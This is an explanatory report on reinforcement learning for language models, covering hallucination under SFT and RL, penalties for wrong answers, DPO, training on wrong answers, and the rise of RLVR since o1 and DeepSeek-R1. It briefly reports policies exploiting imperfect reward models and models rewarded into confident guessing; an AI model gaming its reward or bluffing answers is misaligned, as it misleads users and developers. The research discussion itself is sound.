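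The argument that Goldberg considers decisive comes from a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI and the lead author of the PPO paper. It applies to questions the model must answer from memory, such as "What are common causes of flu?", and not to requests to summarise a supplied text or write a story. If the model already knows the fact given in a demonstration, SFT strengthens the habit of answering from what it knows. If it does not, SFT still raises the probability of the answer. The model may memorise only that fact, which does little harm, but if it generalises, it learns to answer confidently when it does not know. The person writing the demonstration cannot avoid this, because nobody has a list of what the model knows.

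The same reasoning applies to training a student model on another model's answers, a popular way to build cheap chatbots in 2023. The two models have different knowledge, so the student learns to make up some answers and may also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

Goldberg argues that in RL, invented answers will mostly be wrong and score badly, so over time the model should learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain. Goldberg calls the argument provable, but the essay gives no formal proof or experiment. Some supporting evidence comes from an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts at first lowered the rate of made-up answers and later raised it (cited in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

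Developers can partly solve this problem within SFT by testing the model on each question first and writing "I don't know" as the demonstration for those it gets wrong. But the training data then depend on the model's own answers, which is much of what distinguishes RL from SFT.

### Rewards can teach guessing too

Whether RL discourages a model from making up answers depends on how the reward treats a wrong answer compared with no answer. Kalai and colleagues analyse tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed grade this way.

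They wrote about benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to an RL reward. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question about an obscure person's birthday: one lucky correct guess, four wrong guesses and three admissions that it does not know. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven answers −0.38. Training therefore discourages the admissions of ignorance as much as the wrong guesses.

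A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the three admissions get an advantage of +0.54 and the wrong guesses −0.90. More generally, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. The expected score of a guess is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering, and one that is 95% sure would expect to gain half a point.

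Goldberg had suggested a similar scale, with a high score for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, but warned that it would be hard to get right. Too large a penalty for errors could teach the model to decline every question. RL also can't reinforce abstaining if the model never writes "I don't know", so Goldberg recommended starting with some SFT on examples of abstaining.

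RL can also make a model's confidence less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right before RL, but less closely afterward. But they also cite work in which RLHF and DPO reduced false statements, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

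Models from 2026 differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include refusals and partial answers. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answers 79% correctly and its net score is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong, which puts its hallucination rate above 50%. On the September version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. These two figures are not directly comparable with the others because the October revision removed the easiest questions.

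None of these numbers isolates the effect of RL. The models differ in their pre-training, demonstrations and rewards, and the companies do not publish enough detail to separate their effects. Still, the drop from 92% to 51% shows that a developer can change the rate a great deal from one model to the next. A low rate also does not require a large or knowledgeable model, since the very small LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate at 8%.

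### Why a reward model helps when it adds no information

RLHF presents a different puzzle. Developers train the reward model on human comparisons, which are its only source of information about people's preferences. Processing data can lose information but never add any, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. Having the reward model score the policy's new answers adds no new human judgement. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, should therefore work at least as well.

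Swamy and colleagues make this precise. Any policy can serve as a reward model that scores each answer by the log-probability the policy gives it. Suppose the developers choose their reward model from the set of all such reward models, and RL maximises the reward plus a bonus for keeping the answers varied. The best policy for a reward $r$ then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. If $r$ is the log-probability under some policy, $e^{r}$ is that policy's own probability, so RL returns that same policy.

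Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. The fitted reward model scores A higher by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and RL with the bonus then produces a policy that writes A 80% of the time. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons also gives 80%. A version of the result that includes a reference model shows that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy, again under idealised conditions.

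They prove a similar result for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains the model to prefer each demonstration to an answer it generated itself. In a simplified version of SPIN, the expected update is identical to that of SFT. The part of the update that uses the model's own answers is equivalent to REINFORCE with the same reward for every answer, so it averages to zero, just as a baseline term does. Sampling the model's answers without judging them therefore adds nothing to the update on average.

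In practice, though, the detour through a reward model helps. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports experiments on summarising forum posts, designed so that the two routes differ only in their training pairs. Offline DPO trains on the human comparisons. For online DPO, the model writes 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the same comparisons ranks them, and the best and worst become the new pair. The model samples only once, before training starts, so "online" here is looser than strictly on-policy RL. GPT-4o then judged how often the resulting summaries beat ones written by people:

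| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same with two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their maze example, a learner can judge a route by knowing only that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze it needs the right direction in every cell. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a good judge but too small to train a good writer. RL then searches only among policies that are optimal according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies. This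 is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits the information available, not how well a network uses it.

They tested several rival explanations:

- **More training.** Online DPO from the SFT model took as many gradient steps as offline DPO and still did better.
- **More data for the optimiser.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO moved the smaller model only from 56.1% to 56.6%, and the larger one from 60.8% to 61.2%.
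- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** With comparisons drawn only from the SFT model's own summaries, the gain from adding online DPO to offline DPO should have shrunk. It remained large, at 8.4 points (from 56.8% to 65.2%), compared with 9.6 points with the original comparisons.
- **Better control of the distance from the reference model.** Both methods used the same penalty, so this could not account for the whole difference.

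Reward models generalised better than policies to unfamiliar summaries. But they also did better on familiar ones, even when both started from the same network and used the same data, and this is the difference that needs explaining.

Other results fit the favoured explanation more directly. When reward models picked the best of up to 25 summaries from a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose about as well as one with 6.9 billion. The explanation also predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, adding online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Another test scored summaries by how many words matched a hidden human summary, in order. A judge would need to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO made no improvement on this test, scoring 0.352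 against 0.354.

This is good evidence, but only for one task and one family of small models. The two-word test also changed the source of the labels, so it did not vary difficulty alone. With unlimited data the advantage should disappear, but in the earlier version of the experiments, Swamy and colleagues found that it stayed at 10 to 12 points however much of the dataset they used. They reply that even the full dataset may be far too small for the advantage to disappear.

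The experiments also compare two ways of learning from preferences, so they apply to demonstrations only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because learning from demonstrations also requires learning the right token at every position. The puzzle hardly arises for RLVR, because running a test suite on a new program shows whether it works, which is information that no demonstration contained.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing valid text is statistically at least as hard as recognising it. Apart from some correction terms, a base model's rate of invalid outputs is at least about twice its error rate when used to classify text as valid or invalid. But for an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, a judge without a reference source has to know the date to check it. The argument that RL helps because checking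 is easy is therefore weakest for the memory questions that Schulman and Goldberg had in mind, unless the judge can look up the answers.

### The demonstrator's ceiling

Imitation aims to match the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues measure success as the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's, without assuming that the expert performs well. If a demonstrator solves 80% of problems, a perfect copy also solves 80%, because SFT trains the model to reproduce the wrong solutions as much as the right ones.

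Developers can raise this ceiling by discarding demonstrations that fail a check. A model can also outperform its demonstrators by learning from many of them. If 80% of demonstrators get a given problem right and the rest make different mistakes, a model that always gives its most probable answer will be right every time. Neither method helps with problems that no demonstrator can solve.

Learning from comparisons raises the limit further, since people can often recognise better work than they could produce. A model that perfectly imitated the human summaries would beat them about half the time. In the summarisation results, the smaller model beat them only 26.2% of the time after SFT on such summaries, but 59.3% of the time after the best preference training. Most of that gain came from offline DPO, so the comparisons mattered more than the fresh samples. However, GPT-4o judged the summaries,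 and human readers might have ranked them differently.

A reward model learns from people's choices, so it still cannot reliably reward an improvement that those people would not notice. A verifier that runs code or checks a final number does not have this limit, and gives full reward to a correct solution even if no demonstrator could have written it. But the model has to produce that solution before RL can reinforce it, and researchers disagree about how often RL takes a model beyond what it could already do.

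## When does it help to learn from wrong answers as well as right ones, and why?

If a model samples eight answers to a hard problem, six may be wrong. Rejection sampling discards those six. GRPO and PPO also train on the wrong answers, making them less likely, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Wrong answers take as much computation to generate as right ones, so discarding them wastes computation if they contain useful information. How much they add depends largely on how well the model can already do the task and whether it generated the answers recently.

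### Comparing a right answer with a wrong one

Two rollouts for the sticker problem might be "2 × 3 = 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11" and "5 + 2 = 7. 7 × 3 = 21. The answer is 21". Both take the same numbers from the problem, work in two steps and end with the same phrase. They differ in which operation comes first, and that decides the reward. Training on the right answer alone makes all of its features more likely, including those unrelated to being right. Training on both with opposite signs pushes the shared features up and down by similar amounts, so what remains is mainly the effect on the order of operations. Researchers call such answers contrastive samples. The cancellation is exact only for an opening that both answers share word for word, because each token's probability depends on everything before it. Once the answers diverge, the amount of cancellation depends on how similarly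 the network treats similar passages.

Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, measured how much of a one-sided signal can be irrelevant. They computed the probability of every token in a model's rollout with and without a correct reference solution in the prompt. Adding the solution changed the log-probabilities of style words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" by 0.263 on average, and those of numbers and mathematical symbols by only 0.083. They then repeated the measurement with a wrong solution in the same template, also labelled as correct, and subtracted one set of changes from the other. The largest remaining differences fell more often on mathematical content. This experiment compares hints, not scored answers, but it uses the same principle of subtracting what the two sides share.

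Training a model to prefer one answer over another can help even when both are wrong. Suppose the problem is 5 + 2 × 3. One rollout multiplies first but then adds 5 and 6 to get 12, while another adds first and gets 21. SFT on the first rollout would teach a false sum, whereas training the model to prefer it to the second mainly teaches the order of operations. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference training can improve a model even when the preferred answers are weak. It also cites experiments by Yao and colleagues in which training on pairs of wrong answers, one closer to the truth than the other, improved results on tasks such as writing biographies.

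### What one wrong answer teaches

In the three-answer example, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only B is wrong. Suppose the model samples once and produces B. Rejection sampling discards it and learns nothing. With the average reward as a baseline, B has an advantage of −0.5, and the update to the logits is

$$-0.5 \times (-0.2,\; 0.5,\; -0.3) = (0.10,\; -0.25,\; 0.15)$$

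This raises the probability of both correct answers, although the model produced neither. C gains more than A because each alternative is pushed in proportion to its current probability. One step of size 1 raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.50 to 0.59.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for individual tokens. The downward push on a token with probability $p$ contains the factor $1-p$, which is 0.01 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.5 when $p = 0.5$. Much of a wrong answer is ordinary grammar, to which the model gives probabilities close to 1. Penalising the answer hardly changes those probabilities, so it does little damage to the model's command of language.

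However, penalizing a wrong answer doesn't show which alternative is right. It worked in the example because both alternatives to B were correct. Suppose instead that the only correct answer has a probability of 0.001, B has 0.5, and other wrong answers share the rest. Even if training eliminated B and divided its probability among the others in proportion, the correct answer's probability would rise only to 0.002, so one correct rollout would be far more informative.

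### Why the average update stays the same

With fresh samples, the baseline changes individual updates but not their average, as the three-answer example shows:

| Sampled answer | Probability | Update from correct samples only | Update with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | (0.80, −0.50, −0.30) | (0.40, −0.25, −0.15) |
| B | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.10, −0.25, 0.15) |
| C | 0.3 | (−0.20, −0.50, 0.70) | (−0.10, −0.25, 0.35) |
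| Average | | (0.10, −0.25, 0.15) | (0.10, −0.25, 0.15) |

The baseline reduces the variance. With it, every possible sample lowers B's logit by exactly 0.25, instead of by 0.5 half the time and not at all otherwise. The difference would hardly matter with thousands of fresh rollouts per prompt, but Zhu and colleagues drew 8, and Xiong and colleagues drew 4.

Training only on right answers and training only on wrong ones also have the same expected gradient, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so raising the total for correct answers lowers the total for wrong ones by the same amount. In the example, a reward of −1 for B and no update for the others gives (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) half the time, which again averages to (0.10, −0.25, 0.15). If the two kinds of training behave differently in an experiment, the cause must be the limited number of samples, the use of old rollouts, or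 details such as clipping and averaging over answer length.

Training only on correct answers can make a model's answers less varied when the number of samples is limited. Suppose training has eliminated B, leaving A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6. Every answer is now correct, so GRPO makes no update. Training on correct answers alone still updates the model on every sample. Sampling A raises A's logit by 0.6 and lowers C's by 0.6, while sampling C raises C's by 0.4 and lowers A's by 0.4. These updates cancel on average, but not exactly in a finite run, so the model can drift towards always giving the same answer.

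Old rollouts cause a different problem for training with negative weights. Suppose developers sample once from the starting model and then take many steps on that data without correcting for its age. If they use only the correct answers, the model stops changing once A and C reach probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their shares of the filtered data. With advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, the update remains (0.10, −0.25, 0.15) however far the model has moved. B soon disappears, but C's logit gains another 0.05 on A's at every step. After 100 steps, A has a probability of less than 0.5%, though it is correct. The baseline is no longer harmless because the average is over the old model's answers. Negative weights on old data therefore need a limit, such as clipping.

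### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

A group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong gives GRPO no signal, because every reward equals the group's mean. For a model that solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that this happens in a group of $G$ rollouts is $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

| Chance of solving the prompt | No signal from 8 rollouts | No signal from 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
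| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost never |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |

Prompts that are much too easy or much too hard thus waste most of the computation spent on them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, had this problem when they trained models on logic puzzles. Early in training, a batch often contained few groups with both right and wrong answers, and sometimes none. When this happened, they sampled a second batch, and if there were still too few mixed groups, they duplicated the ones they had.

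Even a low success rate is enough to start learning, although GRPO can't learn from a puzzle that the model never solves. In another experiment, the model had solved a puzzle in 1 of 16 attempts. Within a few dozen steps of training on that puzzle alone, the model was solving it most of the time.

Plain REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for errors does train the model on groups where every answer is wrong. But much of the probability it removes from the sampled answers is likely to go to other wrong answers, as in the example where the correct answer had a probability of 0.001.

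### How much of GRPO's lead over rejection sampling comes from contrast

Xiong and colleagues compared these methods on mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. The figures are average percentages on three benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| REINFORCE, with rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
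| Rejection sampling with clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE without all-right and all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

GRPO beat rejection sampling by only 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. REINFORCE also uses wrong answers but did worse than rejection sampling on both models, so using wrong answers carelessly can be worse than discarding them.

Xiong and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's weaker performance relative to GRPO mainly to groups of sampled answers that are all wrong, since removing only the all-right groups from the Llama model's training did little. But subtracting each group's mean reward brought no improvement, although it also reduces the update from an all-wrong group to zero. If those groups were the whole problem, subtracting the mean should have solved it too, so this explanation for GRPO's advantage is incomplete.

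Rejection sampling, which trains only on right answers, learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO, which also trains on wrong answers, overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the rejection-sampling policy fell much faster than GRPO's. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different continuations, and a policy with low entropy keeps producing similar answers and rarely finds a new way to solve a problem.

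Xiong and colleagues then raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 for the Llama model trained with rejection sampling, which uses no wrong answers. This kept the entropy more stable and improved the later results. Wrong answers therefore seem to help partly by keeping the model's output varied, which developers can also achieve in other ways.

### Training on only right answers or only wrong ones

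Zhu and colleagues tested the two signals separately by training two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 7,500 competition problems. One version learned only from its correct rollouts and the other only from its wrong ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

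| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model trained only on wrong answers came within a percentage point of GRPO at pass@1, and its pass@256 did not fall. Training only on right answers also improved accuracy, but the model could no longer solve nearly 6% of the problems, even with 256 attempts. The entropy of the model trained on right answers fell quickly, while the entropy of the one trained on wrong answers stayed close to its starting level. The AIME figures are less reliable because that test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and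 50.0% is a single problem.

The two kinds of training have the same expected gradient, so these differences must come from how the updates work in practice. Zhu and colleagues drew eight rollouts per problem and split each batch of 1,024 problems into mini-batches of 256, so some updates used answers generated by a slightly older policy. They attribute the differences to how each correct sample lowers the probability of all its alternatives, including other correct ones, while each wrong sample raises the probability of its alternatives. Training on wrong answers also stops once the model no longer makes mistakes.

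This success depended on a model that was already good at mathematics. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on other tasks, including SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles that their models could hardly solve. To train on both right and wrong answers, they used DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards groups without a signal.

| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, SynLogic |
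|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Right answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Both | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |

Training on wrong answers alone did not improve performance on the puzzles. This is expected when the correct answer starts with a tiny probability, because penalizing one wrong answer mostly shifts probability to other wrong answers. Entropy stayed high here too, but this didn't help because the variety was among wrong answers.

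Wu and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers alone works only when the model is already proficient at the task. Their results mostly fit this. The one exception is Llama, which they count as weak at mathematics but which did slightly better on MATH500 when trained on wrong answers alone than on right answers alone.

The SynLogic results are also the best evidence here that combining right and wrong answers matters. Adding wrong answers to right ones raised Qwen's score from 24.8% to 42.6%, even though training on wrong answers alone didn't help. The likely reason is that penalizing an error shifts probability to other answers, and more of it goes to good solutions once correct rollouts have made them more probable.

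### DPO: contrast without new samples

DPO applies contrast to a fixed set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derive its loss from the RL objective with a KL penalty. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so it is impractical to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

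$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards, and $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers have the same prompt. The policy can therefore serve as its own reward model. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, and let $m$ measure how much more strongly the policy favours $y_w$ than the reference model does:

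$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Fitting the policy to the comparisons then means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right)\right]$$

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so $m$ is zero and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Each pair moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, multiplied by $\beta$ and by a weight. The weight is the probability that the policy, used as a reward model, assigns to ranking $y_l$ above $y_w$. It starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as the policy learns to separate the pair. This limits how far repeated training on old data can push the parameters. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight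 could make the model degenerate.

Suppose the pair in the three-answer example is A preferred to B. The difference between the two gradients on the logits is

$$(0.8,\; -0.5,\; -0.3) - (-0.2,\; 0.5,\; -0.3) = (1,\; -1,\; 0)$$

SFT on A lowered the logit of C, which is also correct, but DPO doesn't change it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that a DPO step raises an answer's probability if that answer wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and doesn't update an answer that appears in no pair.

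### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it goes down if the preferred answer's probability halves while the rejected answer's falls to a tenth of what it was. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Several earlier studies had observed it. It matters because the lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair.

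Displacement can't happen in the three-answer example, where each answer has its own adjustable logit. In a real network, the logits of all tokens depend on the same internal state. Suppose, for simplicity, that each token's logit is an internal value $h$ multiplied by a fixed number, which is −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training has to increase $h$. An increase of 1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 2, but raises that of "Yes" by 2. Real networks use long vectors instead of single numbers, and training changes the tokens' vectors as well, but Razin and colleagues show that the same effect arises when the vectors of the preferred and rejected answers are similar.

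In one experiment, researchers trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When a small model, OLMo-1B, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Such shifts are sometimes harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" took its place.

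The harmful kind also occurs with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. This worked better than the common remedy of adding an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

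*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on test prompts as well as on training data, and links it to how developers build preference datasets. For the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, several language models answered the same prompt and GPT-4 chose between the answers, which often produces pairs that are close in meaning. This is a difficulty for contrastive training in general, because similar answers show more precisely what made one better, but if the network represents them too similarly, DPO can lower the probability of both.

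### Which wrong answers are worth using

Setlur, Garg and colleagues studied this question in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024). They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on new mathematics problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then had a fine-tuned model solve the same problems and trained the original base model on the fine-tuned model's correct solutions. This was as effective as doubling the number of problems.

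Adding more of these solutions eventually stopped helping, and on grade-school problems it made the results worse. The verifier checked only the final number, so some "correct" solutions contained wrong or irrelevant steps. To confirm that such steps were the cause, Setlur and colleagues inserted more of them into correct solutions. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had produced the originals.

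Wrong answers helped only when Setlur and colleagues chose the pairs carefully. Ordinary DPO, which contrasted a whole correct solution with a whole wrong one, did not improve on SFT. It penalised good steps in wrong answers along with the mistakes. To find the step where each answer went wrong, they took eight wrong answers per problem and sampled continuations after every step to see how often the model could still reach the correct answer. They cut each wrong answer off at the step where this happened least often and used the shortened version as the rejected half of the pair.

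DPO on these pairs was as effective as having eight times as many problems for SFT, but extra problems helped SFT only a little. According to the fitted curves, error falls in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on grade-school problems and $D^{-0.05}$ on competition problems, where $D$ is the amount of data. Eight times the data would therefore cut errors by about 27% and 10%, respectively.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tried to improve the wrong answers themselves. They trained a separate model with GRPO and a reversed reward, so that it earned the most for solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. They then used these as the rejected answers in DPO, on models that had already been through RL. For comparison, they also ran DPO with ordinary wrong answers found by sampling. Averaged over the seven benchmarks they used, the scores were:

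| Training | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| RL, then DPO with convincing wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

The paper's averages are lower because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight. Ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse. Convincing ones helped by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, less than the 2.03% improvement reported in the abstract. The larger Qwen model's whole gain came from ARC, a test of school science, where its score rose from 85.7% to 90.4%. Its average on the other six benchmarks fell slightly. These results are weak evidence that convincing errors improve mathematical reasoning, but fairly good evidence that ordinary ones can do harm after RL.

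The labels also have to be correct. Di and colleagues repeated the procedure on the larger Qwen model before RL, without requiring the "wrong" answers to be wrong. The model's average on the five mathematics benchmarks dropped from 33.3% to 27.0%, whereas training with answers that were actually wrong raised it to 34.5%.

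## What set off the surge of interest in reinforcement learning, and what has it consisted of?

REINFORCE dates from 1992 and PPO from 2017, but until late 2024 most developers of language models used RL only as a fairly short last stage of training. Then OpenAI and DeepSeek showed that a longer RL stage on problems with checkable answers could make a model much better at reasoning. By late 2026 some developers were spending more GPU time on RL than on pre-training.

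### From human preferences to checkable answers

RL became a normal part of chatbot training through InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022. Its three training steps, which Lambert calls canonical, were SFT, training a reward model, and RL with PPO. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022, and other companies soon adopted RLHF.

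Developers using RLHF had little reason to make the RL stage long. A reward model is imperfect, so a policy trained against it for too long learns to give answers that score well but that people dislike. A program that checks the final answer to a math problem is harder to exploit, so training against it can help for longer.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with RL to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. OpenAI also published two charts showing that o1's AIME accuracy rose with the amount of compute spent on RL and with the amount the model used while answering. Both charts plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. Neither curve had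 levelled off, which suggested that developers could make further progress with more RL.

OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1. Researchers elsewhere were already working on similar ideas, and in November 2024 the team behind the open model Tülu 3, which included Lambert, introduced the name RLVR for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But nobody had yet published a training method that matched o1's performance.

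### DeepSeek publishes a recipe

DeepSeek did so in January 2025, with two models. It trained the first, R1-Zero, to test whether RL could produce long reasoning without any SFT. It started from its own base model, V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A short template told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. DeepSeek used GRPO to train the model on problems in mathematics, code and logic. Simple rules computed two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the format. DeepSeek left out learned reward models because it expected the model to exploit their errors over a long training run.

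R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7%. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward directly favoured length. Longer reasoning let the model check its work and try another approach, and rollouts in which it did this were correct more often.

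However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, since neither reward discouraged this. DeepSeek therefore trained the second model, R1, in four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand long, readable examples of reasoning.
2. RL on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, with solutions selected by rejection sampling, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions.
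4. A final round of RL that combined checkable problems with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, about the same as the version of o1 then available. R1-Zero is stronger evidence of what RL can do on its own, but other developers had more reason to copy R1's recipe. DeepSeek also released the weights of both models, so outsiders could examine and build on them.

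In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) credited RL with the rapid progress of reasoning models, which were solving more real software problems at lower cost. Software was a natural next step because test suites provide a reward and companies were willing to pay for the result. A year later, *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) put the annual revenue of the six largest coding assistants at over $30 billion.

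### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

R1's RL stage was cheap compared with the pre-training of its base model. Lambert compares three models in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour:

| Model | Pre-training | RL | RL relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
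| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

Beam comes from Reflection AI, a New York company founded by former Google DeepMind researchers. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Beam's RL used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. That is about four minutes of GPU time per rollout. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small with nine days of RL on 2,048 GPUs. The company said pre-training took under three days but didn't say how many GPUs it used, so the ratio of 4 depends on Lambert's estimate of about 1,500.

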